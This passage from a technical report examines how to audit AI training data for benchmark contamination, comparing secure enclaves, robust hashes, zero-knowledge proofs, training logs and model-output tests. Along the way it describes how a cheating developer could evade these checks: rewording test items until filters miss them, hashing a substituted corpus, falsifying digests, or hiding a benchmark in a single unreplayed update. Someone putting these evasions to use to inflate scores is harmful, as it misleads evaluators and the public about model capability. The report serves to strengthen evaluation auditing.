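The pilot mentioned in the first section applied this method to a commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and the benchmark organisation MLCommons tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from MLCommons' safety benchmark AILuminate. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed before. An enclave on Google Cloud with an NVIDIA H100 processor held both the model weights and the prompts. AVERI decrypted and assessed the outputs. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model on its own private prompt set.

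In 2024, the privacy organisation OpenMined had run a much more limited trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, using the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of enclaves at less than 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. Rajore and colleagues had measured the overhead in 2024, when they built TRUCE, a platform for testing models on private benchmarks. On an H100, the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 took 0.0530 seconds per sample without protection and 0.0535 in an enclave, about 1% longer. For the much smaller BERT, the increase was about 18%. Running Llama 2 under a cryptographic protocol took 12.27 seconds per sample, about 230 times as long as without protection, and the two machines running the protocol exchanged almost 200 terabytes for 5,153 samples.

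The pilot also had security gaps. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it, and AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders cannot exactly reproduce builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave's guarantee holds only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against the user. In the pilot, the cloud provider also owned the model, so it was the party the prompts had to be protected from.

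The pilot kept the prompts secret during testing, which prevents one kind of future leak. It did not search Gemini's training corpus, so it provides no evidence about whether similar questions were already in it.

### Searching a corpus inside an enclave

The same technology could hold a corpus and a benchmark instead of a model and a benchmark. The developer would stream its corpus into the enclave, the owner would upload its items, and an ordinary search program would compare them in plain text. Nobody has reported doing this with a commercial training corpus.

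The search could use any measure of similarity. It could look for an item inside a long document without cutting the document into windows, or compute the edit distance for each suspicious passage. The impossibility results for compressed digests would not apply, because the program would have the full texts.

The computation would take little time. The simple shingle search in the previous section took about one core-day, and computing the shingle positions inside the enclave might take another, so even an 18% overhead would hardly matter. Moving 45 terabytes of text into the enclave would take about ten hours at 10 gigabits per second.

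A corpus search would also avoid the pilot's problem with proprietary code. Code for running a commercial model can contain trade secrets, but a program that counts shared shingles does not, so both parties could read all of it and compile it themselves. Reviewing the program would still take effort. Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, not computing power.

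Neither side could change the program after approving it, so a developer could not fill in false verdicts as it could with otFPSI. The program could also limit what the owner learns, for example by accepting only 1,000 items and reporting only which ones matched. The owner could still submit invented items, but the enclave could first run an agreed check on them without showing them to the developer.

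Using an enclave requires both parties to trust the chip manufacturer, whose lowest layers of firmware are closed source, whoever verifies the attestation, unless they do it themselves, and the software to have no exploitable flaws. The developer might prefer to run the enclave in its own data centre so that the corpus stays there, but the benchmark owner would then depend on the hardware to resist an attacker with physical access. A neutral cloud provider would reduce that risk, but the developer would have to send it the corpus in encrypted form.

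### Choosing between the routes

The table compares a search of this kind with the syndrome design, the robust property-preserving hash (PPH) with the shortest digests, and with otFPSI.

| | Syndrome design | otFPSI | Plaintext search in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | no missed copies if the developer computes the digests correctly | exact for the fingerprints if both parties follow the protocol | exact for the chosen measure if the enclave is secure |
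| What the owner can learn | much of the corpus at high thresholds, and the answer to any guess | verdicts on a limited number of strings | only what the approved program releases |
| Interaction | one message from the developer | both parties online throughout, or two servers | both parties approve the code and upload their data |
| Trust | the holder of the digests will not misuse them | the other party, or both servers, will follow the protocol | the chip manufacturer, the attestation service and the software |

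None of these methods shows that the developer put in the corpus it actually trained on.

For a developer willing to trust the hardware, the enclave is the most practical choice, because it hides the corpus better than digests do and needs far less communication than otFPSI. An owner that does not trust the hardware with its questions could ask the developer to run its half of otFPSI inside an enclave. Attestation would show the owner that the program fills in the verdict table correctly, and the questions would never enter the enclave in readable form. A developer that broke into the enclave could falsify the verdicts but could not read the benchmark, provided that the oblivious transfers withstand a cheating party. The traffic would remain at 650 petabytes, so this would be feasible only for a small part of the corpus.

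## Experiments on the contamination that text matching misses

Even a correct finding that a corpus contains no near-duplicates doesn't rule out other kinds of contamination. *MidTool* (2026) describes a training dataset whose makers searched it for items from three benchmarks, using matching software from the team behind the open language model Olmo 3. The software flagged fewer than 20 candidates, and a manual check found that all were false alarms. The makers concluded only that they had bounded verbatim overlap, and left similarity of meaning to future work.

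How strongly such a result supports a benchmark score depends on how common semantic duplicates are in real corpora and how much they raise scores.

### Rewording a test until the filter misses it

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, tested a strategy that a cheating developer might use. They had a strong language model reword each test question, and reword it again whenever a contamination filter still found a match. They then fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter models on the reworded tests and scored them on the originals.

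| Benchmark | Score before | After training on reworded questions | After training on the original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

For comparison, GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval. A filter that looks for shared runs of ten words found none of the reworded questions. The MMLU models were heavily exposed to the reworded test, going through it 16 times.

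One of their examples shows the effect on a shingle encoding. A GSM8K question about the eggs laid by Janet's ducks has 52 words, and its rewording has 54. The numbers and the story are the same, but the two versions share no run of five words. The Hamming distance between their shingle sets is therefore 48 + 50 = 98, the same as for two unrelated questions of these lengths, so no threshold could separate the rewording from an unrelated question.

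Such rewordings also occur without any intent to cheat. The test set of the mathematics benchmark MATH includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and its training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" Yang and colleagues found similar pairs for 1.6% of the MATH test. In CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model, they found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval. A developer that uses machine-written training text can therefore end up training on benchmark questions even if nobody copied them.

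### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report the largest search for semantic duplicates so far. They used Olmo 3 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text.

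1. An embedding model converted every text and every benchmark item into a vector.
2. For each item and each of five training datasets, the researchers took 100 candidates from the 0.1% of texts whose vectors were most similar to the item's.
3. The language model Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs it had accepted.

Their definition of a semantic duplicate covers any training text from which a model could learn enough to solve the test item. This includes the same problem in different words and a harder problem that contains the item as a special case.

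By this definition, the data contained duplicates of 75.9% of the 468 problems from the programming contest site CodeForces and of every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The MBPP result is unsurprising, because its tasks include computing the volume of a sphere, and any large collection of code will contain a function for that. A manual review found no duplicates of the problems in MuSR, a set of murder mysteries generated from logical outlines.

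The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first judge's errors. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It missed 30.4% of CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of MBPP pairs in which the test item was a special case of the training text. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues' conclusion that their prevalence figures are lower bounds is doubtful for the share of items with at least one duplicate, because one false positive is enough to count an item. If the judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each candidate, about 99% of items with 100 candidates would have a false duplicate before the second model's check. However, the judge accepted about 40% of the sampled MBPP candidates, far more than errors could explain. False positives are less of a concern for the CodeForces figure, since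 the judge accepted none of the hand-labelled pairs that were unrelated or shared only a technique.

### What standard filters remove

The researchers then rebuilt the filters that AI companies have described in their publications and ran them on the confirmed pairs. The table gives the share of pairs that each filter removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared string of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
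| Shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full Olmo 3 pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full Claude Opus 4.5 pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at similarity 0.8, plus a check for runs of 13 words | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Software for detecting copied code | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings at similarity 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

There were 1,150 CodeForces pairs, so the MinHash filter removed just one.

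The table shows that a second round of text matching would add very little. These percentages do not measure how much of all contamination the filters catch, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and may have removed the copies that were easiest to find before the search began.

Most developers rely on text matching. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases and found that every method named was lexical, meaning it compares characters or words. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic filter, and it gives no details. A robust hash over shingle sets is also lexical, so it would be no better at matching reworded problems to the originals.

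### How much semantic duplicates raise scores

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves. In the table, "seen" items are those whose duplicates were in the training data. The last column shows a control in which the model trained on non-duplicate texts with similar embeddings.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates: seen / unseen | Similar texts |
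|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 65.3 to 68.6 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 48.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 22.9 |

The MuSR row shows results for the type of semantic duplicate with the largest effect, and the ZebraLogic row shows results for plain paraphrases. On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised the score by up to 22 points, even on items that had no duplicate in the training data. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and those that combined paraphrasing with reordered clues and substituted categories lowered the score to about 28.

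Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that the gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. The related benchmark for MuSR was a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%, so little can be concluded from a flat score there. The related benchmark for MBPP was HumanEval, and training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55.3 to 67.0. This looks more like a general improvement in programming.

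Some of the gain on MuSR also came from imitating a better reasoner. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions in the training data, and scores were four to five points lower when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them instead.

A second experiment used an amount of contamination meant to be realistic. The researchers fine-tuned three base models either on 10,000 ordinary examples or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by duplicates of MuSR items (four duplicates for each of 125 items). After ten passes through the data, the scores were as follows.

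| Model | Items | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each difference was statistically significant. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4 at the fifth pass to 51.0 at the tenth. The two versions did not differ at the fifth pass.

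The rate of duplicates in the experiment may not have been realistic. The researchers estimated that 4 in 10,000 training texts are duplicates of a given MBPP task, and applied that rate to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates. Because they duplicated 125 items at once, duplicates made up 5% of the training data. An appendix mentions tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP task among roughly 350 million texts, which would be more than a thousand times lower. The two figures are compatible only if the appendix's figure counts just the candidates that the judge examined.

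### Why verbatim copies still matter

The same study gives a strong reason to use plain matching. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 test puzzles appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the last stage of its training. The share was at least 70% for puzzles on grids of 4 × 4 or larger. Comparing ordinary hashes of the puzzles would have exposed this overlap. The Olmo team had reported its model's ZebraLogic score, and has since fixed the error.

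Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues consider the leaked puzzles the likely cause. But the score had risen by 10.4 points in the previous stage, whose data contained no duplicates, so some of the later gain may reflect better reasoning.

Exact copies also raise scores the most on the items they reveal. In the experiment with 500 duplicates, exact copies brought the two Qwen models to 99% or more on seen items, while semantic duplicates left them below 78%. A developer that wants a near-perfect score on a secret benchmark therefore gains most from exact copies, which a near-duplicate search can find.

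The effect of contamination also depends on the number of copies. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems. Scores stayed close to those of clean models with ten copies or fewer, but jumped to the maximum at around 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training text.

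Even one copy of the test in the training data lowered the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Schaeffer and colleagues used the clean models to estimate the lowest loss on the test that an uncontaminated model could reach with any amount of computing power. Almost all models whose training data included a single copy of the test had a lower loss than that.

Later training can weaken the effect of contamination. Adding more fresh text diluted the copies. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training set improved test loss for models trained on few copies but worsened it for models trained on many.

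If scores rise only after about 100 copies of each item, even an LSH is adequate for finding accidental contamination, because it is very unlikely to miss every copy. The robust hash's guarantee against missing a single copy would then matter mainly for catching deliberate cheating. But larger models gained more from any given number of copies, and 344 million parameters is tiny by current standards, so the threshold may be far lower for a commercial model.

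### Looking for the effect in the model's answers

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, the contaminated models, which had memorised particular texts, scored practically zero, like the clean ones. This does not contradict the results of Yang and colleagues, who trained much larger, already capable models on rewordings and tested them on the originals.

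The result suggests that rewording a test and checking whether the score drops is another way to find contamination. The evidence is harder to interpret when a model's training is unknown. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) finds that rewording can raise or lower scores, so a drop may partly reflect sensitivity to wording.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose a different test in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*. Several copies of a model delete parts of each question, reword the rest and add noise, and the same model then answers from their combined output. They argue that, on a clean benchmark, this should not produce better results than answering from one faithful transcription. In a trial with 100 questions, several models did better with the noisy versions, which Song and colleagues read as a sign of contamination. But several imperfect restatements might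 also make a question clearer to a model that was not trained on it.

### Which duplicates a Hamming threshold could find

Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of their confirmed pairs by how the training text duplicated the test item. The last column below gives an assessment of whether the shingle encoding, with suitable windows and threshold, would place the two texts close together.

| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP | Detectable by a Hamming threshold |
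|---|---|---|---|
| nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% | yes |
| paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% | only if few words differ |
| different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% | no, unless the task description is also copied |
| different natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% | no |
| complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% | only if the wording is almost the same |
| more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% | rarely |
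| different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% | no |

Even a threshold that caught every paraphrase would cover only the first two rows, about 25% of CodeForces pairs and 22% of MBPP pairs. The ducks question shows that a threshold would miss many paraphrases. Careful matching could still probably do somewhat better than the standard filters, which together removed 10.87%, because 15.3% of CodeForces pairs were nearly verbatim.

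The last row is the largest, but it is debatable whether it counts as contamination. A student who solves one problem with an algorithm and recognises that another can be solved the same way has learned something useful. Yang and colleagues similarly leave open whether it is contamination when a training problem differs from a test problem only in its names and numbers. If an evaluator does not count shared algorithms as contamination, a "far" verdict covers a larger share of what does count, but it still does not cover translations and thorough rewordings.

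### Could a robust hash compare meanings?

A property-preserving hash needs an exactly defined property, but there is no agreed way to measure distance in meaning. The obvious substitute is the distance between embeddings. Yang and colleagues found that no single similarity cutoff worked even within MMLU. A cutoff of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. In Olmo 3's data, only 60% to 85% of candidates with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. A robust hash of the embeddings would reproduce these errors, and the known robust hash for Euclidean distance is too coarse anyway.

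The relation isn't symmetric either, so a distance, which is the same in both directions, can't fully capture it. For example, a model that learns to sort lists of any length can sort a list of five, but a model that learns to sort lists of five may not be able to sort longer ones.

A trained classifier could supply the exact definition of a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned two language models to recognise duplicates. On test pairs labelled by the Gemini judge, the classifiers found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP duplicates, and about 97% of the pairs they flagged were correct. Whether a given classifier accepts a pair is a precise property, so a robust hash for it is conceivable. But the classifier needs both texts together as input, and nobody knows how to compute its output from two short digests. A developer could also search for rewordings that the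 classifier gets wrong, as with NeuralHash.

Another possibility is to have a language model rewrite each text as a standard statement of the problem it poses, and then hash that statement. Two wordings of a problem would match only if the model gave them nearly the same statement, and a developer with access to the model could try wordings until one produced a statement that didn't match.

For now, semantic comparison requires a party or a machine that can read both texts. A secure enclave could run Spiesberger and colleagues' search. Their embedding step took about two days on eight H100 processors. At the same speed, embedding the 45-terabyte corpus assumed earlier would take about 66,000 processor-hours and cost roughly $200,000, assuming three dollars per processor-hour. A language model inside the enclave could then judge the closest candidates, but the parties would have to measure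 its error rates for each benchmark.

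## Whether the hashed data is the data the model was trained on

Every comparison described so far, from MinHash to a language model in an enclave, covers only the text the developer supplies. A contaminated model can pass the check if the developer supplies text other than the model's training data. Robustness does not prevent this, because its definition assumes the developer computed the digests honestly.

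### Substituted data, omitted data and false digests

A developer can delete the benchmark items from a copy of its corpus, hash the copy and train on the original. It can also hash the real pretraining corpus but leave out the data from later training stages. Olmo 3's leaked ZebraLogic puzzles were in its reinforcement learning data, so checking only the pretraining digests would not have found them. Some omissions are unintentional, because a developer that starts from another company's base model, or trains on text that such a model wrote, may not know what data went into that model.

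The developer can also send a value that is not the digest of any text. In the syndrome design, a random string of the right length gives the verdict "far" against practically every item, because the decoder finds no candidate difference. At t = 100, the evaluator could detect this, because the honest digest of a 100-word window decodes on its own into about 96 positions. At t = 50, an honest digest does not decode on its own, so the evaluator cannot tell it from a random string.

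Spot checks would rarely expose the fraud. Suppose the corpus contains one exact copy of each of 1,000 items and the developer hashes 10¹² windows, as assumed earlier. About 13 windows lie close enough to each copy to cause a match, so the developer needs to falsify only about 13,000 digests. If the evaluator picks a million digests at random and asks for the text that produced each one, it has about a 1.3% chance of finding a false one.

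### Committing to the corpus before training

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the usual way for a developer to commit to its data, which is to hash the data together with a random number and publish the result. The random number prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the data, and collision resistance prevents the developer from later presenting different data.

For a large corpus, the developer arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. With four documents, it hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two values into a root. To show later that the third document was in the corpus, it reveals that document, the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two. Anyone can then recompute the root. For 10¹² windows, a proof needs only 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes.

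A commitment also shows that the corpus was final before the evaluator drew the hash functions, which an audit with a locality-sensitive hash (LSH) requires. But it does not show that the developer trained on the committed data, or that they used no other data. A single commitment made before pretraining cannot cover all the training data, because developers create some of the later data with the model itself, so each stage would need its own commitment.

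### Proving that the digests are correct

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains how a developer could use one in an audit by privately computing a function of its dataset, then releasing the output with a proof that it computed the function correctly.

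If the function is a robust hash, the proof rules out false digests. This suits a secret benchmark because the developer proves a statement about only its own data and never sees the benchmark items. The proof does not make the digests more private, so whoever holds them could still decode them or test guesses.

The proof would have to cover every step from text to digest, including the clean-up rules and the hashing of shingles. Nobody appears to have built such a proof for a robust hash. Its feasibility would depend on the computing time per window. Proofs for 10¹² windows would take about 32,000 core-years at one second per window, or about 32 core-years at one millisecond.

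### Proving that the model came from the committed data

ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), comes closest to fully proving that the hashed data is the training data. The developer commits to its dataset and its model's weights, and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request the output of any function of the committed data, along with a proof that the output is correct. In principle, that function could be a robust hash.

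Proof of training is hard to scale because it has to cover every calculation in every update of the weights. The table is based mainly on a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and the figures for zkLoRA come from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| System | Largest model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' protocol (2023) | logistic regression | 1,000 | the whole training | 10 minutes, plus 62 to commit |
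| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 (images) | 3.5 million | one training step | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 (images) | 10.1 million | one training step | 14.7 minutes |
| zkLoRA | OPT-13B | 13 billion | one fine-tuning step on one example | 4.2 minutes, plus 9.2 to commit |
| zkLLMPoT | 13-billion-parameter model | 13 billion | the finished model's loss on chosen texts | 2.2 minutes (estimate) |

At Kaizen's speed, proving a million training steps would take 28 years, and that is for a network of only ten million parameters.

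zkLoRA reaches much larger models by proving only a cheap form of fine-tuning, called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Even so, one pass through 10,000 examples would take about three months on the single A100 processor that Liao and colleagues used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step of 2,048 tokens, depending on the size of the added matrices. At the faster rate, a fine-tuning set of 100 million tokens would take about nine and a half days. These proofs could cover a developer's fine-tuning data, but they take the base model as given. If the contamination occurred in pretraining, they would not reveal it.

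Liang and colleagues leave training out of the proof, which avoids the computation that proving it would take. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the committed model's loss on them. They estimated the proving time by timing separate operations on synthetic numbers and adding up the results. An unusually low loss on benchmark items would suggest contamination, but the developer has to see the items to produce the proof, so the benchmark's owner could use each item only once.

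*ZKPROV* (2025) also skips the individual training steps, and ties a model to a dataset that an authority has signed. For a contamination audit, the auditor also needs to know that the developer trained the model on nothing else.

### Logging the training run

Showing that a developer used no other data is much harder than showing that it used a given dataset. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains first on a private dataset and then on the declared one. The developer could save checkpoints and let a verifier repeat the training between them, but checking every interval means repeating the whole training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check that takes less computation, based on the fact that a model temporarily overfits to text it has just seen. This check can confirm that the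 declared data was used, but it is poor at finding additions, since a model can overfit to the declared data and still have trained on something else.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine a log with random replays.

1. Before each update, a recording program stores short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's internal state and the declared batch of data.
2. After the update, it stores fingerprints of the new weights and state.
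3. It then decides at random, typically with a probability of 1%, whether to repeat the update from the declared data and compare the results.
4. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can alter the log unnoticed.

The declared training program must also be short, so that the developer can't hide data in it. The verifier needs the starting weights, because otherwise the developer could begin with a model that had already seen the benchmark.

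Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with up to 2.02 billion parameters, trained on two processors. With 1% of updates replayed, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. This is the largest demonstration of a method that covers pretraining data.

They report near-certain detection of the amounts of undeclared data that earlier research found were enough to poison a model, but their experiments spread the data evenly over the training run. A thousand benchmark items of 100 words make up about 133,000 tokens, and a large developer's batches often contain over a million, so an entire benchmark can fit into one undeclared update. That update has a 99% chance of not being replayed. The chance that none is replayed is about 90% for ten such updates and about 37% for a hundred. One or ten exposures may do little to raise a score, but the developer also runs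 little risk of being caught. Replaying every update would detect them all, but would take roughly twice the compute of training.

Trust in the log depends on the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program and assume the developer cannot modify or imitate it. Running it in a secure enclave would replace this assumption with trust in the chip manufacturer, and remote attestation would show which program had made the log. No published attestation appears to cover a commercial training run spread over thousands of processors. Verification also requires the finished weights, which owners of closed models would have to give to an auditor or load into another enclave.

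The log has a privacy problem too. It contains a rolling hash of every run of L consecutive tokens so that verifiers can look for known texts. If token r has the number x_r, the hash is

H_r = x_r·a^(L−1) + … + x_(r+L−1) mod p,

where verifiers must know a and p to look anything up. Two neighbouring hashes satisfy H_(r+1) − a·H_r = x_(r+L) − x_r·a^L mod p. Anyone with the log can try each token in the vocabulary as x_r and check whether the resulting x_(r+L) is also a valid token number. With a prime of about 60 bits, practically only the right pair passes, so the hashes as defined reveal the training text.

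The recording program could log digests from a robust hash instead. These digests leak less information at low thresholds, and the developer could no longer hash one corpus and train on another without risking a failed replay. Syndromes are quick to compute, so the overhead would be negligible. Nobody appears to have tried this combination.

### Looking for traces in the finished model

Tests on the model itself do not depend on the developer's account of its corpus, so they can expose an omission that a hash audit misses. They also have error rates of their own and require sending benchmark items to the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, this reveals the items to the developer unless the model is in an enclave.

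An early test, from 2023, uses the order of the questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, by Oren, Meister and colleagues, compares the probability that a model assigns to the published order with its probabilities for random shuffles. Most benchmarks would be equally valid in any order, so if the model was not trained on the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of being assigned a higher probability than all of 99 shuffles.

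To evaluate a method for detecting test sets in training data, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of Wikipedia text with test sets inserted. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times, but only about half of those that appeared two to four times. It requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, and a developer can defeat it by shuffling the questions before training.

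### Planted answers

A benchmark owner can prepare for a leak by planting false answers. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds distinctive phrases, such as "Trust your intuition—select one!", to some questions and assigns each phrase a randomly chosen answer, whether or not it is correct. A model trained on the file tends to give the assigned answer whenever it sees the phrase.

The random choice makes the false alarm rate exactly computable. With ten answer options, a clean model's most frequent answer to questions with a given phrase matches the assigned one with probability 1/10. With eight phrases, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of seven or more is

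8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for one pass on a version of the benchmark MMLU-Pro in which a tenth of the questions had planted answers. All five then matched on at least seven of the eight phrases, while no clean model matched on more than one. When they mixed a smaller set of these questions with more than three times as many from another benchmark, the contaminated models matched on five to eight phrases. Flagging a model at five or more matches still gives a false alarm rate of only 0.043%. These training sets contained at most a few million tokens, so the results do not show how well the method would work in pretraining.

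Planted answers in a secret benchmark would reveal that the file had leaked. But the owner must add them before the leak, and a developer can delete any it spots. They also can't reveal training on a question's original source, such as a textbook, because the source doesn't contain them. Cheng and colleagues do not promise to detect every contaminated model.

*CapBencher* uses questions with several correct answers and accepts only one, chosen at random, rather than planting wrong answers. With two correct answers per question, even a perfect model that has not seen the answer file should score about 50%. On 1,000 questions, a score of 60% would be more than six standard deviations above that limit, which is strong evidence of a leak. However, a model that can solve 30% of the questions would score about 15% without leaked answers. If leaked answers added 30 points, its score would be 45%,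 still below the limit, and the leak would go undetected.

Another option is a benchmark that doesn't need secret questions, such as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' *P4Bench*. Its questions are public, and the model's provider gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has a correct answer. This works for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as *P4Bench*'s logic and discrete-logarithm problems. A developer could still solve the public problems by other means and train on the solutions.

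### An audit that sees only single tokens

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that return only text. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document and has it predict the next token, with and without first showing it excerpts from three similar documents in the same dataset. The excerpts tend to correct the model's predictions if the text is new to it, and to disrupt correct predictions if it has memorised the text. In one example, the excerpts corrected two predictions and disrupted eleven on a patent text from the training data, but corrected ten and disrupted one on a newer patent text.

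Only about 10% of positions change, so testing every position would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues therefore test 16 positions per document, chosen from the words the document shares with the excerpts. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries.

On 11 open models with known training data, the method detected 89% of the datasets used in training at a false alarm rate of 5%. Its AUC was 0.952, meaning a randomly chosen dataset from the training data scored higher than a randomly chosen unseen one about 95% of the time. Three earlier methods that also use only a model's text output had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.73. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the training data, so style or subject may account for part of the difference in scores between the two groups.

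The method did not work on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, which made their results unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that were probably in the training data scored about the same as material from 2026. Strong models predict so many tokens correctly without the excerpts that the excerpts can correct few predictions. Some providers have also stopped letting users supply the start of a reply, which the method requires. Lau and colleagues add that such evidence alone cannot prove that a developer used particular data.

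A positive result from any of these tests can contradict a hash audit that found no matches. A negative result adds little support to the audit, because the tests look for the effect of a whole dataset, usually repeated several times, while the robust hash is meant to find a single copy.

### What developers disclose and what insiders can search

Outsiders can check little of what developers say about decontamination, including the text-matching filters they name and the score comparisons they report for GPT-4 and Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues point out that nobody can verify how well such filtering worked without access to the training data, which is public for Olmo 3 but not for commercial models. Reuel and colleagues list verifying training data as an open problem in technical AI governance.

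An auditor inside the company could search the corpus in plain text, without digests or proofs. The auditor could also compare the corpus with storage records and training logs, and ask staff which datasets they used. The benchmark owner would have to trust the auditor with the items, and the auditor would need a way to search for them without leaving them on the company's systems.

Anthropic gave staff of the evaluation organisation METR employee-like access in October 2026, and OpenAI embedded outside assessors in November.

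It is unclear whether either arrangement covers training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which predates both arrangements, notes that developers typically grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. No public report appears to describe either company's evaluators searching a corpus for benchmark items.

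Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to information including model internals, training processes, compute allocation and governance records. Their summary does not list training data separately. They define four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the developer, such as a substituted corpus, only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so even an auditor with inside access would for now have to rely partly on the developer's word about which data it had used.
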